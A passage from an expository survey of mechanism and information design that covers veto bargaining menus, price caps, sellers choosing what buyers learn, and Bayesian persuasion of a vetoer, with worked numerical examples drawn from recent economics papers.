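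To show that a menu solves the relaxed problem, Kartik and colleagues attach a *Lagrange multiplier*, a kind of weight, to each type's constraint. These weights cannot be negative, so their running total must never fall as $v$ rises. For full delegation, the running total below $v = 1$ is $\kappa F(v) - u'(v)f(v)$, so the condition for full delegation is that this expression never falls. They prove that their conditions are necessary as well as sufficient when Proposer's losses are a mixture of linear and quadratic, so if a condition fails in that case, some mechanism, possibly with lotteries, does strictly better than the menu.

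### Why better-aligned Vetoers get less choice

Among interval menus, Proposer offers less choice when Vetoer's ideal is more likely to be close to his own. Suppose he puts equal weight on a policy's distance from his ideal and on the square of that distance. If Vetoer's ideal $v$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, he offers the full range. If its density is $\frac{1}{2}+v$, he offers only policies from 1/4 to 1, and if it is $\frac{1}{4}+\frac{3}{2}v$, only those from about 0.58 to 1. He compromises to avoid a veto, which is less likely when Vetoer's ideal is close to his.

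Older theories of delegation, which go back to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1977 work, usually predict the opposite. In those theories, a superior gives a subordinate discretion because the subordinate knows something about which decision is best for both of them, and he gives her more if their interests are similar. In veto bargaining, Vetoer's information concerns only her own preferences, and Proposer would ignore it if she had no veto.

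The two theories therefore make opposite predictions about when Congress will leave decisions to the president. Kartik and colleagues suggest that the 2007 dispute over Iraq war funding fits their theory. The Democratic-controlled Congress passed a bill that required American troops to leave by April 2008. George W. Bush vetoed it, and Congress then passed a version that replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress. Congress gave more discretion to a president it disagreed with because it needed his signature.

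One case cannot settle the matter, and a systematic test would be difficult. Legislators may also value an executive's expertise. A president may also choose before a bill passes, by telling Congress which of several versions he would sign, so a bill that looks rigid may be one he picked from a menu.

The prediction also depends on what "better aligned" means. Kartik and colleagues require that, for any two ideals between 0 and 1, the higher one become more likely relative to the lower one. Under weaker definitions, Proposer may offer more choice to a Vetoer whose likely ideals have shifted towards his own. Moving the status quo closer to Proposer's ideal can also widen the range of policies he offers.

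### When both sides prefer the menu

A menu that is better for Proposer than a single proposal might be worse for some Vetoers. That depends largely on how far Proposer is willing to lower his smallest offer, which depends on how many Vetoers would take advantage of the concession. If he lowers a single proposal $a$, he gets less from every Vetoer with an ideal above $a/2$. In the informative equilibrium of Matthews's model, where the outcome is the same as from a menu of $a$ and 1, lowering $a$ gets him less only from those with ideals between $a/2$ and $(1+a)/2$. If he offers every policy from $a$ to 1, lowering $a$ gets him less only from those with ideals between $a/2$ and $a$.

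The gain from avoiding vetoes is the same in each case, so Proposer concedes most when he offers an interval. In the running example, his lowest offer is 2/3 when he makes a single proposal, about 0.586 after a veto threat, and 0 in the best interval menu. Kartik and colleagues prove that, if Proposer does better by compromising and a technical condition holds, the best interval menu starts lower than the other two offers. If an interval menu is also the best menu overall, Proposer is better off than with a single proposal or cheap talk, no Vetoer is worse off, and some are better off.

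This result does not extend to other menus. If Proposer could offer only his ideal and one compromise, he would choose 1/2 as the compromise in the running example. A Vetoer with an ideal of 0.7 would take it, but she would prefer the 0.586 she could get by threatening a veto, and would like a single proposal of 2/3 even more.

Vetoer can sometimes improve the menu by revealing something about herself. Kartik and colleagues consider a customer who can prove that her type lies in a certain range. Suppose the salesperson's payoff is linear and the density of types falls over a small range of low types, then rises. If nobody reveals anything, he may show only the best product. But there is an equilibrium in which customers with low types identify themselves and see the full range of cheap products, while the others still see only the best one. Some customers gain and none lose. If the salesperson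 would show every product anyway, no customer can gain by revealing her type.

### Price caps and school grades

Regulators face a closely related problem when they limit a monopolist's prices without knowing its costs. A price cap is a menu of all prices up to some maximum, and a firm that cannot cover its costs under the cap can veto the menu by shutting down. *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers* (Amador and Bagwell, 2022) gave conditions under which a price cap is optimal when the regulator and the firm cannot pay each other. Under some of these conditions, the cap should be high enough to keep every firm in business. Otherwise it can be best to set a lower cap and let high-cost firms shut down, just as Proposer may set a minimum that some Vetoers with positive ideals refuse. However, the regulator's preferences depend on the firm's costs, whereas Proposer's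 do not depend directly on $v$.

If the regulator can also tax the firm, but not subsidise it, a tax on high prices may work better than a strict cap. Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, found simple conditions under which the regulator should leave prices below a benchmark untaxed and tax higher prices at increasing rates, which may become prohibitive.

*Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) shows that this kind of problem, choosing which decisions to allow an informed person, is mathematically equivalent to choosing what to tell a person who is free to decide.

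School grades illustrate the connection. Suppose a school gives a pass for marks from 50 to 79 and a distinction for marks of 80 or more, and an employer sees only the grade. She can hire everyone, everyone with at least a pass, only those with a distinction, or nobody. The grade boundaries are therefore a menu of hiring thresholds. If the school abolishes the distinction, it removes 80 from the menu, and an employer who prefers a threshold of 75 must choose between 50 and hiring nobody. The school cannot stop her from hiring everyone or nobody, so these options are always on the menu, like the status quo in veto bargaining.

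The two problems are equivalent only after the decision and the unknown fact swap roles and the payoffs change to match. If the payoffs stay the same, the outcomes can differ. Suppose a person wants her decision to match a number drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. If she learns only whether the number is above 1/3, she chooses the middle of the remaining range, which is 1/6 or 2/3. If she knows the number but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, she switches between them at 5/12 instead of 1/3.

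The equivalence lets economists solve one problem with results about the other. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk used it to show that a price cap is the best way to regulate a firm when demand is linear and the distribution of costs has a single peak, and that the cap should be higher if the firm can shut down. Their 2019 version covers menus without lotteries and information schemes that pool only neighbouring values, as school grades do. The version published in *Econometrica* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2025) extends the equivalence to lotteries.

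## 1994 to 2026: sellers who also choose what the buyer learns

A buyer often does not know what a good is worth to her until she has tried it, and the seller can decide how much she learns beforehand. He can allow a test ride, hand over an inspection report or show her a single photograph. An *information structure* is the rule that determines what signal a party receives about her own type. If the buyer is risk-neutral, a signal matters to her only through her *posterior mean*, the value she expects after seeing it. The seller can average different values together, but he cannot make the posterior means more spread out than the true values.

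The seller also has to commit to the information structure. A seller who profits from every sale would like to tell every buyer that the product suits her, and a buyer who expected this would ignore him.

### One good

Suppose the buyer of the bicycle knows only that it is equally likely to be worth \$100 or \$20 to her. The seller asks for \$60, her expected value, and she accepts. If she knew her value, he could earn at most \$50 on average. When values are uniform on $[0,1]$, he charges an uninformed buyer 1/2 and always sells, which earns him 1/2 instead of 1/4. In both examples, keeping the buyer uninformed gives him all the gains from trade, so no mechanism could do better.

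*Multi-Dimensional Screening with Endogenous Information Disclosure* (Cai, Li and Wu, 2025) shows that the difference can be much larger, using the kind of distribution that made a seller's final offer wasteful in bilateral trade. In that bilateral trade example, any price from 1 to 1,000,000 earned the seller 1 on average, but he could charge an uninformed buyer 14.8.

The price that is best for the seller now also produces the largest total gains, but the buyer keeps none of them. Half the time she pays \$60 for a bicycle worth \$20 to her. The participation constraint holds when she decides to buy but may not hold once she has ridden the bicycle home, so the scheme would fail if she could return it for free.

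If the good costs something to supply, the seller should reveal a little. Suppose it costs 0.2 and values are again uniform. Selling to an uninformed buyer for 0.5 earns 0.3, but some of those sales go to buyers who value the good at less than it costs. The seller does better to tell each buyer only whether her value exceeds 0.2. Buyers who learn that it does expect a value of 0.6 and pay that much, so he earns an average of 0.32 per buyer, which is again all the possible gains. He would also charge 0.6 if buyers knew their exact values, but only half as many would accept.

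Lewis and Sappington (1994), in *Supplying Information to Facilitate Price Discrimination*, were among the first to ask how much a seller should let his customers learn. They found conditions under which he should give them either the best information available or none. We can see why in a simple case. Suppose the buyer's signal equals her true value with probability $\alpha$ and is otherwise a random draw from the same distribution, and she can't tell which. To sell to a share $z$ of buyers with uniform values, the seller must charge

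$$\alpha(1-z) + (1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

For any fixed $z$, his profit is linear in $\alpha$. His best profit at each $\alpha$ is the highest of these lines, so it is greatest at one end, where $\alpha$ is 0 or 1. With no information he sells to everyone at the average value, and with full information he sells at a high price to buyers who value the good highly. Giving no information earns him more if the good costs less than about 0.41 to supply. A signal that reveals only whether a buyer's value exceeds the cost would earn him more than either, but no choice of $\alpha$ produces it.

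With several bidders, the seller needs to know who values the object most, so keeping everyone ignorant is wasteful. Bergemann and Pesendorfer (2007), in *Information Structures in Optimal Auctions*, showed that he should sort each bidder's possible values into a finite number of groups, and should treat bidders differently even if they are identical beforehand. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on $[0,1]$. The best auction earns about 0.417 if both know their values, and selling to one uninformed bidder earns 0.5. The seller can instead tell the first bidder only whether her value is above 1/2 and offer her the object for 3/4. If she refuses, he offers it to the second bidder, who has learned nothing, for 1/2. These two take-it-or-leave-it offers earn 0.625 on average, out of a possible 0.667.

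*Information Design and Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2026) describes the best policy for a seller who must use an ordinary second-price auction and can design only the information. He should let bidders with lower values learn their exact values and tell the rest only that their values are high. The high bidders then bid the same amount, which raises the second-highest bid. On average, about two bidders belong to this top group, however many there are in total.

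Eső and Szentes (2007), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction*, let the seller charge for information. Their buyers already know something about their values, and the seller controls what else they learn but cannot observe it himself. Eső and Szentes found conditions under which he should reveal everything and can earn as much as if he could observe it. In the example with a cost of 0.2, he could charge a completely uninformed buyer 0.32 for a trial and the right to buy at cost afterwards. The fee equals her expected gain, so she pays it, but he must collect it before she learns her value.

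### Information chosen for the buyer

Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, asked what a buyer should choose to learn. In their model, the buyer chooses an information structure. The seller sees her choice but not the signal, and then names a price.

The buyer can gain more by learning only part of the information about her value. If her value is uniform between 0 and 1 and she learns it exactly, she faces a price of 1/2 and gains 1/8 on average. She does better with signals that make her posterior mean at least $p$ with probability $0.204/p$, for every $p$ from 0.204 to about 0.873. Every price in that range earns the seller 0.204, so he is willing to charge the lowest. She then always buys and gains 0.296 on average, more than twice what she gains when fully informed.

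This is also the worst information structure for the seller. To push him below 0.204, the buyer would need posterior means more widely spread than her true values, which no signal can produce. Total gains are 1/2, the same as when she learns nothing, and a single price is optimal for the seller in both cases. However, he receives only 0.204 under this structure, compared with 0.5 when she learns nothing.

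### Products of different quality

A seller who can vary quality has a reason to reveal more, because different buyers should get different versions. In *Screening with Persuasion*, Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) study a seller who chooses both the menu and what buyers learn. All buyers see the same menu and prices, but each gets her own signal, such as a product recommendation. Online shops often work this way, personalising search results but usually not prices. Amazon apologised publicly in 2000 after customers discovered it was testing different prices on them.

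In the earlier example, values were uniform on $[0,1]$ and quality $q$ cost $q^2/2$ to make. The best menu for informed buyers had a continuous range of versions and earned 1/12. A seller who reveals nothing can offer everyone quality 1/2 for 1/4, which earns him 1/8. He can do better by telling each buyer only whether her value exceeds 1/3. Buyers above 1/3 expect a value of 2/3, so he sells them quality 2/3 for 4/9. He earns

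$$\frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{4}{9} - \frac{2}{9}\right) = \frac{4}{27} \approx 0.148.$$

The product and price are the same as those of the best single version for informed buyers, which earned 2/27. The new information structure doubles the seller's sales by adding buyers with values between 1/3 and 2/3, who would refuse if they knew their values.

The cut-off of 1/3 is efficient for this product, because quality 2/3 costs 2/9 to make and is worth more than that to anyone with a value above 1/3. Since buyers keep no rent, the seller gains nothing by distorting the quality or the cut-off.

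The following table compares the possibilities for 648 buyers, the number used earlier to keep the figures whole. The largest possible total is 108.

| What buyers learn | Versions on sale | Profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their exact values | Continuous range | 54 | 27 | 81 |
| Nothing | One | 81 | 0 | 81 |
| Whether their values exceed 1/3 | One | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Which third of the range contains their values | Two | 78 | 12 | 90 |

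The last row shows what happens when the seller tries to serve the keenest buyers better by splitting the buyers above 1/3 into two groups at 2/3. If he made the efficient quality for each group, total gains would rise from 96 to 102. But the upper group could buy the lower group's version, so he would have to leave them a rent of 36, and his profit would fall to 66. Cutting the quality of the cheaper version from 1/2 to 1/6 raises his profit only to 78.

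### Why the best menu is finite

Bergemann and colleagues prove that the best menu is always finite when values and qualities are bounded, even if values vary continuously. The main step is to show that the seller gains by merging buyers with nearly equal values. In the uniform example, the best menu for informed buyers gives quality $2v-1$ to a buyer with a value $v$ above 1/2. The seller can merge the buyers with values between $v$ and $v+w$, where $w$ is small.

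First the seller gives all the buyers in that interval the average quality for the interval, without changing what they know. This lowers his profit by $w^3/6$, which is small because the change affects few buyers and moves each only slightly from the quality he had chosen for her.

Next he stops telling these buyers where in the interval they are. Before, he could charge for the step up to their version only what the least keen of them would pay. Now they all expect the average value, which is $w/2$ higher. The step in quality is $w$, so he can raise the price by $w^2/2$. He can also raise the price of every better version by the same amount, since the cheaper alternative has become less attractive. A share $1-v$ of all buyers pays the increase, so he gains

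$$\frac{(1-v)\,w^2}{2}.$$

With $v = 0.7$ and $w = 0.1$, the saving in rent is nine times the loss of efficiency, and with $w = 0.01$ it is 90 times the loss. Bergemann and colleagues describe the saving as first-order and the loss as second-order. Strictly, the saving shrinks with the square of the interval's width and the loss with its cube, but the loss still shrinks faster, so the saving from merging always exceeds the loss when the interval is narrow enough.

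This rules out a continuous range of versions, but not infinitely many separate ones crowded together. To exclude those, Bergemann and colleagues show that each step up in quality must be larger than the one below it. Merging two neighbouring groups lets the seller charge more for the lower step but forces him to charge less for the upper one. If the upper step were no larger than the lower one, he would gain by merging the groups. Because the steps keep growing, they cannot crowd together below a maximum quality, and a similar argument rules out crowding at the bottom of the menu.

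The best information structure can be simple too. The seller divides the range of values into intervals and tells each buyer which one contains her value.

Merging values can increase the seller's profit even when there are only a few possible values. Bergemann and colleagues show that, for evenly spaced values, revealing every value cannot be optimal if their *entropy*, a measure of how varied they are, exceeds about 3.04 bits. Eight equally likely values have an entropy of 3 bits, and nine have about 3.17.

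### When one item is enough

The 2025 paper gives two conditions that together make a single item optimal:

- the marginal cost of quality is convex, meaning that it rises at a constant or increasing rate as quality improves;
- the density of values rises and then falls, or does only one of these, and is concave wherever it falls.

Uniform values and a cost of $q^2/2$ satisfy both conditions, so the seller in the example can earn at most 4/27 with any combination of menu and information.

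An earlier version, by Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2022), concentrated on a seller with a fixed stock of goods of different qualities, who can sell a mixture of them as one item. For this seller, a single item is optimal whatever the distribution of buyers' values, provided the density of qualities never falls. For a seller who makes the goods, a footnote gives a narrower condition than the journal version's, requiring convex marginal cost and a density of values that is either increasing or concave throughout. The journal version's condition also covers, for example, a density that is convex as it rises and concave as it falls.

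A normal or exponential distribution does not satisfy even the wider condition, because it has a long tail of unusually keen buyers. To see why the tail matters, suppose the seller has pooled everyone and considers separating a tiny group with the highest value, $\bar v$. If $\mu$ is the average value and quality costs $q^2/2$, every buyer in the pool gets quality $\mu$. Giving a high-value buyer her ideal quality instead adds $(\bar v - \mu)^2/2$ to total gains, but the seller must leave her a rent of $\mu(\bar v - \mu)$, because she could still buy the ordinary version. Separating her is therefore profitable only if $\bar v$ is more than three times $\mu$.

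Suppose 99 out of 100 buyers value quality at 2 and the other values it at 10. A seller who keeps buyers uninformed and offers one version earns 2.16 per buyer. Letting buyers learn their values and offering two versions raises this to 2.32.

When values are close together, the seller should reveal nothing and sell everyone the same version, whatever the shape of the distribution. If cost is proportional to $q^\eta$, this holds when the highest value is less than $\eta$ times the lowest, or less than twice the lowest with quadratic costs.

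If buyers prefer different varieties instead of all preferring higher quality, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose a buyer of type $v$ gains $u - (v-q)^2$ from variety $q$, before paying, and every variety costs the same to supply. The seller should reveal everything, so that each buyer can find her ideal variety, and charge everyone $u$ for it. He then takes all the gains. Bergemann and colleagues suggest film recommendations on Netflix as an example. Preferences have a similar form in veto bargaining, but Proposer can't do the same because he can't charge for a policy.

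### Several products

Finding the right product matters even more when a seller has several and the buyer needs only one. With two products whose values are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, the best price for informed buyers was about 0.577 for either product, which earns about 0.385. A seller who controls the information can tell the buyer only which product suits her better. She then expects that product to be worth 2/3, so he charges 2/3 for either product and takes all the possible gains.

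Cai and colleagues prove that posted prices can take all the gains whenever the values follow a distribution that treats the products symmetrically. In other cases the seller may prefer a deliberately imperfect recommendation. One of their examples has two products and three types of buyer:

| Share of buyers | Value of first product | Value of second product |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 5 |
| 40% | 6 | 5 |
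| 40% | 0 | 3 |

The seller earns 4.4 if he reveals nothing, and the same under the best scheme that gives every buyer the product she values more. He can instead tell the buyer only whether she is the first type. The other types then expect the second product to be worth 4 to them, and he sells it to them at that price. He can charge the first type 9 for the first product, because she gains 1 from buying it at that price and would also gain 1 from buying the second product at 4. This earns him 5, although the middle type gets the product she values slightly less.

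When the seller also designs the buyer's information, posted prices are always enough to earn the maximum with two products. Cai and colleagues credit the AI model ChatGPT Astra with help on this result. With three products, the seller may still need a lottery. In another example, half of the buyers value the products at 0, 20 and 9, and the other half value them at 4, 0 and 5. The seller reveals the values and offers the second product for 20, or a 4.5 lottery that awards the first or third product with equal probability. Both types value the lottery at 4.5, so the first type gains nothing by choosing it over the second product. The seller earns 12.25 on average. Posted prices of 4 for the first product and 20 for the second earn 12, and Cai and colleagues show that no information structure lets posted prices match the lottery.

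Complicated menus have a limited advantage when the seller also chooses what the buyer learns. One price for all products then guarantees at least half of the maximum revenue, even if the buyer's values for them are correlated. When buyers already know their values and those values are correlated, no menu of fixed size guarantees any share of the maximum revenue.

The proof takes the highest price $p$ at which some information structure makes every buyer purchase something. Buyers whose favourite product is worth less than $p$ contribute at most $p$ to the possible gains. Buyers whose favourite is worth more also contribute at most about $p$, because otherwise the seller could mix a few more low-value buyers in with them and raise the price. The seller earns $p$, and the possible gains are therefore at most about twice what he earns.

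A single price can earn as little as about half the maximum revenue if the products differ greatly. Suppose one product is worth 100 to one buyer in 100 and nothing to the others, and a second product is worth 1 to everyone. A single price earns at most 1 per buyer on average, while separate prices of 100 and 1 earn 1.99. Allowing two prices raises the guarantee from a half to three fifths. If buyers have some information of their own, the guarantee for a single price weakens gradually as that information improves.

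### When the seller does not control the information

Buyers also get information from reviewers and advisers who do not work for the seller. *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2026) studies an adviser who sees the menu and then decides what to tell the buyer. The adviser cares about the buyer's gain but also has a bias $b$ towards quality, so he acts as if her value $v$ were $v + b$.

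In the uniform example, the seller would like the adviser to recommend quality 2/3 at a price of 4/9 to everyone with a value above 1/3. An adviser with a bias of at least 1/3 does this. He might like to recommend it to even more buyers, but their average value would then be too low to justify the price, and they would stop trusting him. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 recommends the product only to buyers with values above 0.567, so the seller loses many of his sales.

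The seller responds by offering more versions. For a bias of 0.1, the best finite menu has three versions, with qualities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. It earns him about 0.107, and buyers gain 0.028. Total gains are 0.135, less than the 0.148 when he controls the information. At a bias of 0.01 he offers 25 versions. An adviser with no bias reveals everything, and the seller goes back to the continuous menu and earns 1/12. Buyers gain most from an adviser with little or no bias, but a small reduction in bias can hurt them because the seller changes the menu.

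Full information is the natural outcome here because prices are fixed before the buyer learns anything, so better information can only help the buyer choose. In Roesler and Szentes's model, the buyer decides what to learn before the price is set, and staying partly ignorant can lower that price.

A buyer may also learn from the mechanism itself if she uses it repeatedly. Doval and Smolin (2026), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, give an example in which the buyer's value is 1/2 or 1 and demand is equally likely to be weak or strong. Only the seller knows which. The value is 1 with probability 1/3 when demand is weak and 2/3 when it is strong. In a single sale, the seller can give the good away if demand is weak and charge 1.5 if it is strong, without telling the buyer in advance which it is. A low-value buyer thinks demand is strong with probability 1/3 and expects to pay 1/2, while a high-value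 buyer thinks it is strong with probability 2/3 and expects to pay 1. Each expects to pay her full value, so the seller takes all the gains, 0.75 on average.

If the seller keeps using this mechanism while demand stays the same, the buyer learns the state of demand from her first purchase and refuses to pay 1.5 again. Doval and Smolin prove that when a designer faces one buyer who learns in this way, it is optimal to disclose some information first and then offer a fixed menu. Here the seller should reveal whether demand is weak or strong, then charge 1/2 if it is weak and 1 if it is strong, which earns him about 0.583.

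### Information for both sides of a trade

When buyer and seller each have private information, coarser signals can increase the total gains from trade. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$. The buyer learns only whether her value is above 1/3, and the seller learns only whether his cost is below 2/3. If her value is above 1/3, she expects it to be 2/3 on average, and if his cost is below 2/3, he expects it to be 1/3 on average, so both accept a fixed price of 1/2. They trade with probability 4/9 and together gain 1/3 on average when they do, so expected total gains are 4/27, or about 0.148.

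Fully informed traders gain 0.125 at the same price and at most 0.141 under any mechanism. The coarser signals yield larger gains even though the parties sometimes trade when the seller values the good more than the buyer does.

Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal Information Structures in Bilateral Trade*, looked for the combination of information structure and mechanism that maximizes total gains. If each side has two possible values, the best combination always achieves more than 95 per cent of the first best, whereas the best mechanism for informed traders can achieve less than 90 per cent. For more general distributions, each party learns only which interval contains their value under the best information structure, and the best mechanism needs no lotteries.

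## 2023 to 2025: a single proposal becomes optimal when Proposer designs Vetoer's information

Suppose a lobbyist wants to weaken an environmental regulation and needs one legislator's approval. How far the legislator wants to weaken it depends on how much harm would follow, which neither of them knows. The lobbyist can draft the bill and commission a study of the harm. Kim and colleagues asked what he should propose and how much the study should reveal. As far as they know, earlier models of veto bargaining never included Proposer's ability to make a case for his proposal, and so underestimated his power.

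In the model, both sides know the distribution of Vetoer's ideal policy $v$, but neither knows $v$ itself. Proposer chooses an experiment that can reveal $v$ fully, partially, or not at all, and he commits to reporting the result truthfully. Vetoer has quadratic losses. Proposer's loss can be any smooth convex function of the distance from his ideal of 1, so he is never risk-seeking.

Kim and colleagues consider two orders of events:

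- *Persuasion first*: both sides see the result of the experiment, and then Proposer makes his proposal. An interest group that commissions an opinion poll before it drafts a bill is in this position.
- *Proposal first*: Proposer cannot adapt his proposal to the result, because he has to propose before it arrives or because only Vetoer sees it. A committee that recommends a job candidate, for example, has to name the candidate before it can argue for her.

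Under proposal first, Vetoer ends up knowing something that Proposer doesn't, so one might expect him to gain from offering a menu.

### What an uncertain Vetoer accepts

Let $m$ be Vetoer's posterior mean, the ideal she expects to have after seeing the result. She accepts a proposal $p$ if it gives her an expected loss no larger than the status quo does:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-v)^2\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[v^2\big], \qquad\text{or}\qquad p^2 - 2pm \le 0.$$

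For a positive $p$, this means $p$ is at most $2m$. This is the 1978 model's rule, with her expected ideal in place of her known one. How uncertain she is doesn't matter, because with quadratic losses it adds the same amount to her expected loss from either policy.

In the running example, Vetoer's ideal $v$ is uniform on $[-1,1]$. If she learns nothing, her expected ideal is 0, so she refuses every positive proposal and Proposer gets $-1$. He can do much better by revealing only whether $v$ is positive. When she learns that it is, she expects an ideal of 1/2 and accepts a proposal of 1. This happens half the time, so he gets $-0.5$ on average, which already beats $-0.583$, the upper limit on his payoff from any mechanism if Vetoer knew her ideal.

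He can improve on this by moving the cut-off below zero. If the experiment reveals only whether $v$ exceeds some $s$ between $-1$ and 0, good news arrives with probability $(1-s)/2$ and gives Vetoer a posterior mean of $(1+s)/2$. Proposer then offers $1+s$, the most she will accept. His expected gain over the status quo is

$$\frac{1-s}{2}\times\big(1-s^2\big),$$

which is largest at $s = -1/3$. So he reveals only whether Vetoer's ideal is above $-1/3$ and proposes 2/3. She accepts two thirds of the time, and his payoff is $-1 + 16/27 = -11/27$, or about $-0.407$.

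The best single proposal to a Vetoer who knows her ideal is also 2/3, but she accepts it only a third of the time. An informed Vetoer accepts $p$ if her ideal lies between $p/2$ and 1. An uncertain Vetoer accepts it if her expected ideal is at least $p/2$, so Proposer can pool all the ideals above $p/2$ with an equally wide range below it. With uniform ideals, this doubles the chance of acceptance, and therefore Proposer's expected gain, for every $p$ he might consider, so the best proposal stays the same.

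### Why no other experiment does better

Proposer could choose a more elaborate experiment, with many possible results. To rule these out, Kim and colleagues first reduce each experiment to the distribution of posterior means it produces, since nothing else about it affects what Vetoer accepts. As in a sale, these means cannot be more spread out than the true ideals, so no experiment could, for example, give Vetoer a posterior mean of $-1$ half the time and $1$ the other half. Any distribution that meets this condition and has the same average as the true ideals is possible.

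Under persuasion first, Proposer sees $m$ before he proposes. With quadratic losses, his payoff is then

$$U(m) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } m \le 0,\\ -(1-2m)^2 & \text{if } 0 < m < 1/2,\\ 0 & \text{if } m \ge 1/2,\end{cases}$$

and he wants the possible distribution of $m$ that makes the average of $U(m)$ as large as possible. This average is linear in the distribution. As in the sale of one good, Bauer's maximum principle therefore guarantees that some optimal choice is an extreme point. Wang (2026), in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*, recounts what these extreme points look like when the unknown varies continuously along one dimension. They reveal some values exactly and pool the rest in intervals, with at most two posterior means for each interval.

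Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, supplied the test that identifies the best one. Take any convex function $\phi$ that never lies below $U$. For every experiment,

$$\mathbb{E}[U(m)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\phi(m)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\phi(v)].$$

The second inequality holds because a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. The right-hand side does not depend on the experiment, so it is an upper bound on the payoff from any experiment, and an experiment that reaches this bound is optimal.

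For the running example, let $\phi$ equal $-1$ up to $m = -1/3$ and then rise along the straight line $-1 + \frac{4}{3}\left(m + \frac{1}{3}\right)$. The line touches the curve $U$ at $m = 1/3$, where both have a height of $-1/9$ and a slope of 4/3, and lies above it everywhere else to the right of $-1/3$. A third of the possible ideals lie below $-1/3$, where $\phi$ is $-1$. The other two thirds average 1/3, and since $\phi$ is straight over that range, its average there is its height at 1/3. The limit is therefore

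$$\frac{1}{3}\times(-1) + \frac{2}{3}\times\left(-\frac{1}{9}\right) = -\frac{11}{27},$$

exactly what the cut-off experiment earns.

In *The Persuasion Duality*, Dworczak and Kolotilin (2019) interpret a function like $\phi$ as the prices a wholesaler offers for a producer's raw materials, which here are Vetoer's possible ideals. Measured as gains over the status quo, an ideal below $-1/3$ has a price of zero, and an ideal of 1 has a price of 16/9. Proposer could gain only 1 from a Vetoer whose ideal he knew to be 1, but the price is higher because he can pool the keenest Vetoers with reluctant ones, raising the average ideal enough that both accept a proposal.

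The same kind of experiment is optimal for any distribution of ideals that has a continuous, positive density. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) call an experiment *upper censorship* if it reveals values below a cut-off and pools those above it, and they characterise the payoffs for which it is always optimal. In veto bargaining, Proposer loses nothing by also pooling the ideals below the cut-off, because the status quo remains in place for all of them.

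The best experiment leads to only one positive policy because Proposer dislikes risk. Suppose two of its results gave Vetoer posterior means of 0.2 and 0.4 with equal probability. Proposer would propose 0.4 after the first and 0.8 after the second. If he merged the two results, he could propose 0.6 every time, which gives the same average policy without the risk.

Matthews's veto threats also sort Vetoers into two groups, but in that case the keenest Vetoers identify themselves and Proposer compromises with everyone else. The experiment here identifies the most reluctant Vetoers, and Proposer doesn't try to distinguish among the rest.

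### When to say nothing

If Vetoer's ideal is certain to be positive, Proposer should reveal nothing. His proposal is twice her expected ideal, up to a maximum of 1. Experiments cannot change her expected ideal on average, so they would only make the policy less predictable.

Revealing some information to Vetoer can help Proposer when her ideal point may be negative, because bad news then hurts him less than it otherwise would. A legislator who learns that she would prefer stricter regulation cannot get it, since the lobbyist proposes nothing and the old rules stay in force. Good news, however, lets the lobbyist ask for more.

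Let $\mu$ be the average ideal before any experiment, with $0 < \mu < 1/2$, and let $\underline{v}$ be the lowest possible ideal. Kim and colleagues prove that giving no information is optimal if and only if

$$2u'(2\mu)(\mu - \underline{v}) \;\le\; u(2\mu) - u(0),$$

where $u$ is Proposer's payoff. The two sides are the benefit and the cost, per Vetoer, of identifying a tiny group with ideals near $\underline{v}$. Removing them from the pool raises the average ideal of the others, which lets him raise his proposal. But he loses the agreement of the group itself. If he wouldn't gain by identifying even the most reluctant Vetoers, he should identify nobody.

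When Proposer has quadratic losses and ideals are uniform between $\underline{v}$ and 1, the condition holds if $\underline{v}$ is at least $-1/3$. If it is lower, the best cut-off is always $-1/3$ and the best proposal is always 2/3. The table shows what Proposer earns from the best single proposal in each case:

| Lowest possible ideal | Vetoer knows her ideal | Vetoer learns nothing | Best experiment |
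|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.506 | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| −0.5 | −0.605 | −0.250 | −0.210 |
| −1 | −0.704 | −1 | −0.407 |
| −3 | −0.852 | −1 | −0.704 |

In the first row, Proposer offers 0.8 and an uninformed Vetoer always accepts, although she would refuse half the time if she knew her ideal. If both learned her ideal, he would get only $-0.306$, so he prefers that both stay ignorant. Kim and colleagues observe that persuasion is especially valuable when the two sides expect to disagree. Persuasion improves most on giving no information in the third row, the running example. When the range extends further down, it helps him less because good news becomes too rare.

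### Why a menu adds nothing

Kartik and colleagues showed that a single proposal is rarely the best mechanism when Vetoer knows her ideal. Kim and colleagues proved that a single proposal is always optimal when Proposer also chooses the best experiment for informing Vetoer about her ideal.

Suppose persuasion comes first and leaves Vetoer with a posterior mean of $m$. Proposer knows as much as she does, so he has nothing to learn from her choice. Whatever procedure he uses, she must expect to do at least as well as under the status quo. The best certain policy he can get is therefore the smaller of $2m$ and 1. A gamble can't do better, for the same reason as in the 1978 model, where Vetoer accepted a gamble only if its average was at most twice her ideal. So no mechanism can give him more than $U(m)$.

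Under proposal first, only Vetoer knows the experiment's result. Proposer can offer a menu, hold several rounds of talks or use lotteries, but for each result Vetoer must still end up with something she likes at least as well as the status quo, so he earns at most $U(m)$ from her. He may earn less because he doesn't see the result. The best payoff under persuasion first is therefore an upper limit on what Proposer can earn under proposal first, whatever experiment and mechanism he uses.

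But when persuasion comes first, the best plan uses only one positive policy, which is 2/3 in the running example. Proposer can run the same experiment and offer 2/3 without seeing the result. Vetoer accepts after good news and refuses after bad news, so each of Vetoer's possible ideals leads to the same policy as before. A single proposal therefore reaches the upper limit, which no menu can exceed.

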